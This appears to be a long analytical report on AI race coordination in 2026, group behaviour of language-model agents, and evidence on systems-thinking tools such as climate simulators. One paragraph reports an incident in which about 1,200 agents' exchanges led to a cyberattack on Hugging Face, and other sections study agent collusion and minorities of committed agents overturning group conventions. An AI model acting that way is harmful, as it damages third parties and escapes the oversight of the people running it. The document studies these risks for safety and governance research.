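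| Outcome | Value to the follower | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing while the other pauses | 100 | 100 |
| Both pause | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 30 | 50 |
| Pausing while the other advances | 0 | 0 |

If a country caught cheating in time ends up in a race, the follower keeps the agreement when its chance of being caught is above 57 per cent, but the leader only when the chance is above 80 per cent. Compared with racing, pausing together is worth 30 more to the follower and 10 more to the leader, so these are the most each would pay for inspections. The leader therefore needs closer monitoring but has less reason to pay for it. For similar reasons, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first country to break one would improve its chance of winning.

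Some sceptics of systems thinking consider this kind of two-player analysis sufficient, and it does identify what an inspection regime must achieve. But it treats the value of racing as fixed, and investors can change that value. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. If such contracts stayed in force during a pause in training, the chips would keep accumulating.

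### The coordination attempts of 2026

Some people in the race have described it in similar terms. In 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in a signed statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi reprints the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as quoted in Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

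Gao's remark fits both the case with a disaster risk of 0.6 and the one with 0.7, but the two cases need different remedies. Only penalties will help if each company would cut corners even when the others were safe. If each would be safe provided that the others were, a public count of willing people is already useful. John Schulman of Thinking Machines leaned towards the second view when he said that the statement's main value was shared awareness of the need to coordinate. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also quotes a signatory from Google, Danny Sawyer, who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good and signed because a plan is better than panic, so a signature is weak evidence that someone would support an actual slowdown.

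On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the industry should slow down when safeguards cannot keep up. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the practice. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, by December OpenAI had announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, and Amodei had published a second essay with a five-part plan for legislation.

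Voluntary pledges need safety work to be observable. Embedded evaluators could make it so, but only if they are allowed to tell rivals or regulators what they find. OpenAI has also published how the perplexity of its base models (how badly they predict text, so lower is better) has changed over time, and thezvi, in *AI #196*, notes that OpenAI called on other companies to do the same. Such figures could help outsiders check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. But they also reveal capability, the kind of information that makes the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model more dangerous. In the examples above with full enmity, publishing everyone's capability raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent with two teams and makes almost no difference with five. Publishing such figures is safest alongside an agreement.

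Governments made two further attempts in September. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). After a summit with China, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

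| Attempt | Can rivals observe safety work? | Penalty for cheating | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | No, but it asks for tools that might allow it | None | Individual employees |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly, if they may report | Mainly reputation | At least Anthropic and OpenAI |
| White House accord | Partly, through auditors | Mainly reputation | Six companies |
| US–China dialogue | Only incidents, if countries report them | None | Two states |

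The attempts come closest to meeting the condition of few players, since an agreement among a handful of companies and two states could cover most of the leading developers. None has a penalty like the ones that make pledges work in the simulations, so a company that broke its word would be embarrassed but not slowed down. Governments have made stronger arrangements before. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

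China is the hardest part of coordination for American companies. Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. He also wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could substantially reduce the risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only six to seven months behind. If each country's speed were independent of the other's, as the race models assume, a one-year American delay would lose the United States its lead.

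ChinaTalk disputes that assumption. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models, copy proven methods or benefit from leaks. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates, and Chinese companies might find other ways to advance. Modellers could test how much the result depends on these estimates by making the follower's speed depend on the leader's. Slowing down first would then put the leader at less of a disadvantage than in the standard race.

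## How groups of AI agents behave

Models of an AI race usually treat each company as one player, but a company can run thousands of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and respond to one another. Developers mostly test these agents one at a time, and some researchers claim that groups of them behave in ways these tests miss. If so, agents that each passed their safety tests could still cause harm together, which is also the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

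### Three ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, their goals partly differ, and they miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

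Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination by training one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Testing each copy against its own country's rules would not have revealed the problem. But the researchers built the clash into the training, so the experiment does not measure how often such clashes occur.

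The report also lists seven conditions that make failures more likely. Agents may have private information, or be unable to make promises that others believe. Competition may favour ruthless agents. Errors can spread through a network, and agents that adapt to one another can enter feedback loops. A group may also gain abilities or goals that no member has, and it gives attackers more ways to attack.

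Groups made up of copies of one model have a further weakness, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a flaw 10 per cent of the time, all three miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. Three copies that each miss flaws at the same rate, but always miss the same ones, would all miss it 10 per cent of the time.

### Trading and pricing programs

Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns programs much simpler than today's AI. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators traced this "flash crash" to a large investor's order to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in an already nervous market. The investor's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's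 trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and traded them back and forth. This raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, and the investor's program sells 900 in the next. If the other programs then resell the same contracts until volume reaches 50,000, the investor's program sells 4,500, even though no new investor wants them. The regulators found that in one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

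Tested alone, the investor's program would have sold 9 per cent of the volume, as intended. The feedback explains how the fall grew, but what started it is less certain. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market with orders he meant to cancel, and prosecutors said he had contributed to the crash.

Collusion is harder to spot because it causes no obvious malfunction. In a 2020 working paper, the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations that adopted it raised their margins by about 9 per cent, but only if they had local competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by about 28 per cent when both did.

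Fast reactions can produce this result without any agreement. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €10 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and wins half of the other's customers, it earns €12 an hour. Once the other matches the cut, both earn €8. Over an eight-hour day, the first station gains €4 from the cut if its rival takes five hours to respond. If the rival's software responds in six minutes, the first station loses nearly €16, so neither station has a reason to cut its price.

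Assad and colleagues found that margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the pricing software, which suggests that the programs learned not to undercut each other. However, they had to infer from sudden pricing changes which stations used the software, and they could not inspect the programs' rules.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI language-model agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in an incident that led to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites this investigation. A single incident cannot show what the same agents would have done alone, so researchers also need controlled experiments.

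### How a group acquires a preference

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word. They repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24, all copies of the same language model. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent saw its last five results in its prompt but was not told about a larger group. With three of the four models tested, all 24 agents were using the same letter within about 15 rounds of 24 pairings each. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer.

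The groups also had preferences that their members seemed to lack. When the only letters were Q and M, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, which is consistent with no preference. Yet its groups settled on M more often than on Q because of how the model responded to experience. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. A model that treated the letters alike would give the same figure in both cases. Because of this difference, M succeeded more often early on, and agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded.

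Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied the effect in larger groups. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history. With a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 such histories. Simulated agents then drew their choices from this table, and they behaved much like groups of live models. For a very large group, an equation replaces the simulation:

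dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with history k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term counts agents leaving history k, and the sum counts those arriving.

Groups sometimes strengthened an individual agent's preference and sometimes reversed it. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Between "her" and "his", groups from two models chose "her" and groups from the other two chose "his", although the models' individual preferences were nearly identical. Outcomes also became more certain as groups grew, with the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" over "White" rising from 63 to 100 per cent.

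These results support the claim that testing an agent's first choice would miss the group's preference, but not the broader claim about single-system tests, because the table also comes from testing one model at a time and the group's behaviour can be calculated from it. The group's preference is emergent in Simon's sense, meaning that it is hard but not impossible to infer from the parts. To infer it, testers would need to vary an agent's history and then simulate the meetings between agents. This is practical when agents choose between two words, but not when they write long messages and use software.

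### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent, about one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In an earlier experiment with people, the figure was 25 per cent. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker convention without any committed agents.

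Whether committed agents can overturn a convention depends on their position in the network as well as their number. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using Flint and colleagues' tables. In the most unequal network, half the agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5 per cent had between 36 and 100. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they had the fewest neighbours.

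For most models, a test in which any agent can meet any other would overstate the group's resistance to a committed minority. Among Phi-4 agents, the committed share needed to overturn the stronger word was typically 29 per cent in a fully mixed group but only 13 per cent when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Among Llama agents, the share rose from 24 per cent in a fully mixed group to 31 per cent with fixed neighbours, so a safety rule based on one model could fail for another.

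Conformity can also hold a group in a state its members would not choose separately. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes agents' choices with a model from the physics of magnets. In a common version, an agent chooses option A with probability ½[1 + tanh(βm + h)], where m is A's share minus B's share, β is the pull of the majority and h is the agent's own leaning. With h at 0.1, an agent facing an evenly split group chooses A 55 per cent of the time. If β is 0.5, about 60 per cent of the group ends up choosing A, whatever the starting split. If β is 2 and everyone starts with B, about 97 per cent stay with B. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, including copies of GPT-5 mini, the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew with group size, while the agents' own leaning tended to weaken.

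### Attempts to repeat the naming game

Other teams have reproduced local agreement more reliably than agreement across a whole group. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each linked to three fixed neighbours. Paired agents soon chose the same letter most of the time, but only a minority of groups agreed on a single letter within the first 400 pairings. In clustered networks, neighbourhoods often settled on different letters and kept them. Longer memory made this worse because agents held on to outdated experience.

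Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt the original two-letter game with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. All their versions produced widespread agreement, but the group bias was not clear. M won 7 of 20 runs (35 per cent), and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent. The original prompt asks the model to advise a player as an outside observer. When they changed only that instruction, so that the prompt addressed the model as the player, M won all 20 runs and agreement came three times as fast.

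This shows how much depends on wording, but it also supports part of the original claim, because single agents' first choices were a poor guide to the group in both versions. They chose M on 68 per cent of first moves as observers, yet their groups did not favour it. When they were players, they chose M on only 59 per cent of first moves, and their groups always favoured it.

### Shared resources

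The naming game rewards agreement, so it cannot test what agents do when their interests conflict. In GovSim, a 2024 test that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Each agent could gain by taking more, but if the group took too much, the resource collapsed. The best of the 15 models kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, so the figure is a historical baseline.

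Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) used a related game in *Behavior is Not Enough*. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 10 points per round and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four. A point in the pot returns only 0.4 to the agent who gave it, so a selfish agent gives nothing. If all four give everything, each gets 16 points instead of 10.

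After each round, the researchers asked the agents privately what others usually gave and what an agent ought to give, and included the answers in later prompts. These questions alone raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the model, and no other change raised them in all four models. Letting agents talk brought their expectations closer together but did not reliably make them more generous. Much of the increase in contributions came from the researchers' questions, but an observer who saw only the contributions might have attributed it to a norm of generosity that the group had developed. The experiment used small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-8B, so it does not show whether the strongest models of 2026 would still exhaust the lake in GovSim.

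### Training data, prompts and built-in rules

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) offer two other explanations for the naming results. One is that a rule in the program makes agents keep a word after a match, which makes later matches more likely. The other is that the models were trained on text about such games and may be repeating the known result. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that everyone would eventually agree.

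In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the rule is a standard part of the naming game. They also found that every model they queried described the game as played against one opponent. If agents had kept their first successful word, different pairs would have stuck with different words and the group would never have agreed. Familiarity with the game also does not determine whether Q or M should win, or explain why a minority can reverse the result. The reply is convincing about group bias and tipping points but weaker on agreement itself, because the scoring rewards matching and a model may well have learned how to match.

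The problem extends beyond one game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, last updated September 2026) reports an audit of 576 studies of simulated societies. Six leading models correctly identified what an experiment was about in 65 per cent of cases, and 51 per cent of prompts contained constraints that predetermined the result. When the auditors repeated five experiments with stricter methods, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

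The audit concerns claims about human society, and a model that has read the textbook is a bad stand-in for people. AI safety research, however, studies the agents themselves. If pricing agents keep prices high because they have read about cartels, customers still pay more. But whether agents can tell that they are in an experiment still matters if it changes how they behave.

The layout of a prompt can change a simulation's results even when the content stays the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Downes and colleagues tested the same description of an agent as prose, as bullet points and as a table. They report that changing the layout shifted the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points in one experiment, but by only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3. They also reviewed 28 simulations and found that none fully specified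 its main call to the language model, so other teams have to guess at details that may determine the result.

Researchers can rule out these explanations by changing only who meets whom. In Passaro and colleagues' simulations, Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached agreement when anyone could meet anyone. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, the agents agreed in every run. When the researchers reshuffled each agent's four neighbours before every meeting, agreement disappeared again. The model, the words and the scoring were the same each time, so neither training data nor the prompt can explain the difference. It came from repeated contact between the same agents, which cannot occur in a test of one agent's first choice.

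## Whether systems tools improve human decisions and coordination

Experiments with AI agents can reveal a danger, but people still have to act on it. Suppose a minister spends an afternoon with a simulation of an AI race and learns that a pause in training achieves little if companies keep installing chips. She may then favour limits on chips and later vote for them, and the limits may make an accident less likely. Most evaluations of systems tools cover only learning and opinion, because a questionnaire afterwards can measure both. It takes much more work to find out whether a tool changed anyone's decisions, or whether those decisions helped.

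### How people misjudge accumulation

The case for systems tools starts with a problem that looks trivial. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave students figures for people entering and leaving a department store. This is one version, with a last row the students had to work out themselves.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
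|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Change since the start | +1 | +6 | +7 | +9 | +10 | +12 | +12 | +10 | +1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |

The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest in minutes 6 and 7 and emptiest at the end.

In the original version, Cronin and colleagues gave 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a graph of people entering and leaving a store over 30 minutes. All the students had studied calculus. About 95 per cent could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44 per cent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, as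 if the number of people in the store had to follow the same pattern as the net flow.

Making the task easier hardly helped. Students did no better with a table or written sentences than with a graph. Cutting the data to 12 minutes made no clear difference, and neither did a more familiar setting, such as water in a bathtub. In another experiment, the experimenter told students which answers were wrong, and they could leave early once all their answers were right. Only about one in seven answered each of the harder questions correctly at the first attempt, and nearly a fifth never did, although they had up to an hour.

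A practice exercise helped students somewhat. They had to write down how many people were in a store after each minute if it started empty and ten people entered and five left every minute. Nearly half got this wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15 and so on. After the exercise, 27 per cent of the group could say when a different store was fullest, compared with 8 per cent of an earlier group that had not done it.

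*Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* reports that most people solved stock-flow problems when the experimenters presented them verbally. This seems to conflict with Cronin and colleagues' study, in which written sentences did not help, so how the question is phrased may matter more than whether it uses words or a graph. If a clearer question is enough, governments may need better briefing papers more than simulators.

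The mistake of expecting a total to fall when additions to it slow could matter in negotiations over AI. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, buys 40,000 more each year and retires 10,000. If it agrees to halve its purchases, its total will still grow by 10,000 chips a year. A negotiator who made this mistake would accept a much weaker limit than she intended.

### Climate simulations

The best-studied attempt to correct this mistake is in climate policy. In the World Climate role-play, six delegations negotiate emissions cuts, and C-ROADS, a system dynamics model, calculates the resulting temperature. The first round of pledges typically falls short. Players often ask why carbon dioxide levels keep rising after emissions have started to fall, and the facilitator explains that the atmosphere is like a bathtub that fills as long as more flows in than drains out.

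For *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed players before and after 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in total. They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call an effect of about 0.3 small.

| Measure | Before | After | Effect size |
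|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that people cause climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Knows the likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Understands how carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Feels urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feels hope | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intends to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The result for accumulation comes from a test question, so it does not depend on how much people think they learned. The share who answered correctly rose from a third to a half, a useful gain from a session of at most three hours, though half still got it wrong. The results for urgency, hope and intention are self-reported.

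The study had no control group, and only 42 per cent of participants provided usable answers both before and after. The second survey took place within days, too soon to show whether the effects lasted. However, people required to attend for an unrelated course gained about as much as those who chose to come. American participants who opposed government regulation of markets also became more knowledgeable and more worried, which is encouraging because a tool for coordination has to reach people with different political views.

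People who came to feel more urgency or hope also tended to become more willing to act, but learning more about the climate had no clear link with that willingness. A vivid simulation might therefore motivate people just as well if its model were wrong. This is less worrying for C-ROADS, which closely reproduces climate records since 1850, than it would be for a model of an AI race.

In *Simulating climate policies influences how laypersons evaluate the effectiveness of climate protection*, Landmann, Ziegler and Gaschler (2024) report a randomised experiment that tested a simulator without the role-play. They analysed data from 249 students at a German distance-learning university. Some spent eight minutes using En-ROADS, a simulator of climate and energy policies, to find a way to limit warming to 1.5 degrees. A control group spent the same time studying screenshots of a solution.

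Compared with the control group, students who used the simulator rated carbon pricing as more effective and renewable energy subsidies as less effective. They were no more worried or motivated, and they judged real political proposals no differently. The experiment was too small to detect effects as weak as most of those in the World Climate study, so it cannot show that the role-play is necessary.

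It also found that students who had used En-ROADS were more confident that such tools helped them judge climate policies, but that more of them chose removing carbon dioxide from the air as the most influential measure. Landmann and colleagues consider this mistaken because current technology can remove so little. Using a simulator may therefore make people more confident without making all their judgements more accurate.

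### From opinions to decisions

Politicians and executives have more power to act on what they learn than students do. In *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*, Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) studied leaders in government, business and non-profit organisations. Nearly 1,000 people took part, including mayors and members of Congress, according to Climate Interactive's *New Research*. The researchers surveyed participants before and after each session and held later interviews, in which people could describe what they had done since, though an executive who starts a clean energy fund after a workshop may have been planning it already.

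*Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about lasting effects. According to Climate Interactive's *2025 Impact Report* (2026), the study showed that participants took climate action after the simulations, with effects that lasted for months. To tell whether the simulations caused this, we would need to know how many similar people took such action without them. Climate Interactive helped to develop the simulators, and its director, Andrew Jones, co-authored all three studies by Rooney-Varga and colleagues. This involvement is a good reason for independent teams to repeat the studies, though it does not make the results wrong.

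*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS* avoids self-report by analysing about 1.7 million tweets, comparing 140 policymakers who had used En-ROADS with 447 who had not. Using the simulator was associated with more tweets about the urgency and scale of climate change, even after adjusting for differences between individuals and between months. The association therefore can't be explained by participants having always tweeted more about the subject, but some may have become interested in climate change first, and then both signed up for a session and tweeted more. The study also measured what policymakers said publicly, not how they voted or set budgets.

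### Building models and maps together

In group model building, participants help to make the model, whereas in a climate workshop experts bring a finished one. A facilitator asks participants to name the important quantities, draw arrows from causes to effects, and say where feedback and delays occur. Modellers may then turn the diagram into equations. The process can reveal disagreements. For example, an AI company might assume a regulator can respond within a month, while the regulator knows it needs a year.

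In 2002 Etiënne Rouwette, Jac Vennix and Theo van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases of group model building. Most reports were favourable, and participants often said they had learned something, reached agreement or felt committed to the conclusions. But few of the studies had rigorous designs, and much of the evidence came from the participants or the modellers. A good comparison would be a meeting of the same length with a skilled facilitator and no model, because people may agree more after any well-run discussion. They can also agree on a false model, so evaluators need to test the model's accuracy separately.

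Governments have taken up the simpler practice of mapping a system without simulating it. *Systems thinking and modelling to support transformative change* (Glendell, Hare and colleagues, 2025) cites Britain's environment department and the European Commission as institutions that have begun to endorse systems thinking. The Oxford Systems Thinking Hub lists projects with British government funding, including one that maps China's power sector. Funding shows that officials are interested in the method, but not that it has improved policy.

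In 2007, Britain's Foresight programme produced one of the best-known government maps, which charted the causes of obesity with about 100 factors and 300 links. Obesity in England did not fall in the following decade, more likely because of a lack of action than because the map was bad. Dolly Theis and Martin White examined 689 policies that English governments proposed between 1992 and 2020, and found that most lacked the details needed to carry them out. A map can show where to intervene, but it does not provide the money, the legal powers or an official responsible for acting on it.

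A map can also be too complicated to use. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US-led forces in Afghanistan, saw a diagram of the war that was crowded with arrows. He reportedly joked that when they understood the diagram, they would have won the war.

Glendell and colleagues compared seven systems approaches, including agent-based models and causal diagrams, by rating them from their own experience. In their one example of a changed decision, a mapping tool informed government payments for riverside woodland. They say their ratings are only a starting point, and call for long-term funding to find out whether such tools lead to real change beyond building skills and networks.

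### What Ostrom found about shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied what communities that had managed pastures, forests, fisheries or irrigation canals for a long time had in common. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let people send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The rule limited grazing, and neighbours could check it by counting the cows in a barn.

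In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight design principles that long-lived arrangements tended to share. The table compares them with AI developers' situation.

| Principle | On an irrigation canal | Among AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may take water | The leading companies are well known, but secret projects may not be |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Farmers who get more water do more repairs | Duties could rise with a model's danger, if developers could agree how to measure it |
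| Users help to make the rules | Farmers vote on changes | Companies and states can take part, but most people at risk cannot |
| Monitoring | Neighbours watch the gates | Companies do most safety work in private |
| Graduated penalties | A small fine comes first, then larger ones | Breaking a voluntary pledge mainly damages a company's reputation |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A local water court meets every week | No court has authority over all the rivals |
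| Freedom to organise | The state accepts the farmers' rules | Competition law may restrict a joint slowdown |
| Several layers | Each canal has rules within those for the river | Company policies, national laws and a few international agreements exist, but do not fit together well |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found Elinor Ostrom's design principles for managing shared resources well supported, although they split three of the principles into two parts each. The evidence is mainly a correlation across cases. Communities that trust one another may find it easier both to adopt good rules and to look after a resource, so copying the rules might not produce the same success.

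In a 1992 laboratory experiment, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight people repeatedly divide tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. With the larger token allowance, groups that could not talk gained only about a fifth of what the resource could have yielded. Groups that could talk between rounds gained over 70 per cent, although nobody enforced their promises. When people could fine one another but not talk, they spent so much on fines that less than a tenth of the possible gain remained. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines kept about 90 per cent.

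Marco Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment in 2010, in which participants harvested a resource that spread and regrew on a screen. Again, costly penalties improved harvests only when people could also communicate. Talking lets people agree on what counts as cheating before anyone punishes it. These results qualify the race models in which a strong enough penalty works on its own.

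Rival states differ from these volunteers in important ways. The volunteers could see after each round how heavily the group had used the resource, whereas a government may not know that a rival has trained a dangerous model. The volunteers also played for small sums and could recover from a bad round. In a 1999 article in *Science*, Ostrom and four colleagues warned that village institutions might not work for the whole world, because global problems involve more people, more cultural differences and faster change, states can usually refuse to join an agreement, and people have only one globe to experiment with.

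AI developers have one advantage over the world's farmers and fishers, in that only a few companies and states would have to agree at first. The pace of change may be a greater obstacle, because a rule about AI may be out of date within a year, whereas a village can adjust its grazing rules over generations.

### Overlapping authorities and institutional fit

Ostrom also defended polycentric governance, in which many authorities at different levels make decisions somewhat independently. In studies of American police forces in the 1970s, she found that small departments often served neighbourhoods better than large ones, while specialised work such as crime laboratories benefited from larger scale. She later applied the idea to climate change and argued that cities, regions and countries should act without waiting for a global treaty.

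Whether overlapping authorities make people safer depends on how they are connected. Suppose three AI regulators each have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw. If a developer needs approval from all three, at least one will find the flaw about 88 per cent of the time. If any one approval is enough and the developer applies to only one regulator, the chance of finding the flaw is 50 per cent, or lower if some regulators are more lenient and the developer picks the most lenient. Polycentric governance works well for problems that each place can reduce locally, such as air pollution from traffic, but less well when one careless jurisdiction can endanger everyone.

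The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, uses the idea of institutional fit to look for such mismatches. *Policymaking for the Long-term Future* argues that institutions need to improve their spatial, temporal, functional and representational fit. In AI, poor spatial fit might mean that a national regulator has no authority over models trained abroad. Most of the European Union's technical standards for AI are still unfinished more than three years after the Commission requested them, which suggests poor temporal fit. A regulator that can impose fines but not inspect a data centre lacks functional fit, and one that hears from companies but not from the people their products affect lacks representational fit.

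The four dimensions make a useful checklist, but they can conflict. A global body would cover more of the problem than a national one but would probably take longer to decide, so better spatial fit could mean worse temporal fit. People using the checklist would still have to judge how much delay is worth accepting. In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, Jaakko Kuosmanen of the think tank Demos Helsinki proposes six principles for long-term government, including public participation and policy experiments, which he illustrates with Finland's programme of government experiments. Neither proposal includes evidence that institutions adopting it make better long-term decisions.

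### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Tabletop exercises let people practise decisions they have never had to make. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choose policies and research projects, and respond to the consequences. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between teams often made the situation less stable. Players reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust. Cybersecurity proved more important than many had expected.

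These observations can suggest what to prepare for. They are weaker evidence about how real governments would behave, because the game's designers decide how dangerous racing is and how easily players can check an agreement. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who run the game, thought it had been effective in showing players how complex AI governance is, but they did not measure whether players later made different decisions at work.

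Role-play has a better record at predicting how conflicts end. In 2005 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared predictions for eight real conflicts, which he had disguised. People who acted out the roles, mostly students, reached the actual decision about 60 per cent of the time. Game theorists who read the same descriptions were right about 30 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. The sample was small, and participants chose from a short list of possible decisions. Still, the result suggests that people can discover something by interacting that they would miss by thinking alone. If this also holds for AI, role-play might help a government anticipate a rival's response, even if it does not make anyone more cooperative.

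### Which results could carry over to AI

Lessons about accumulation should carry over to AI most easily. Chips accumulate by the same arithmetic whether companies cooperate or compete, and a negotiator can learn it without access to confidential information. Trainers could test officials on AI versions of the department-store problem before and after a workshop, and again some months later.

A simulator for AI policy would be harder to justify than C-ROADS because it would have no comparable record of accuracy. Users might mistake its designers' assumptions for facts. To guard against this, designers could let users try two or three models that disagree, then test whether they can say which assumption causes the difference.

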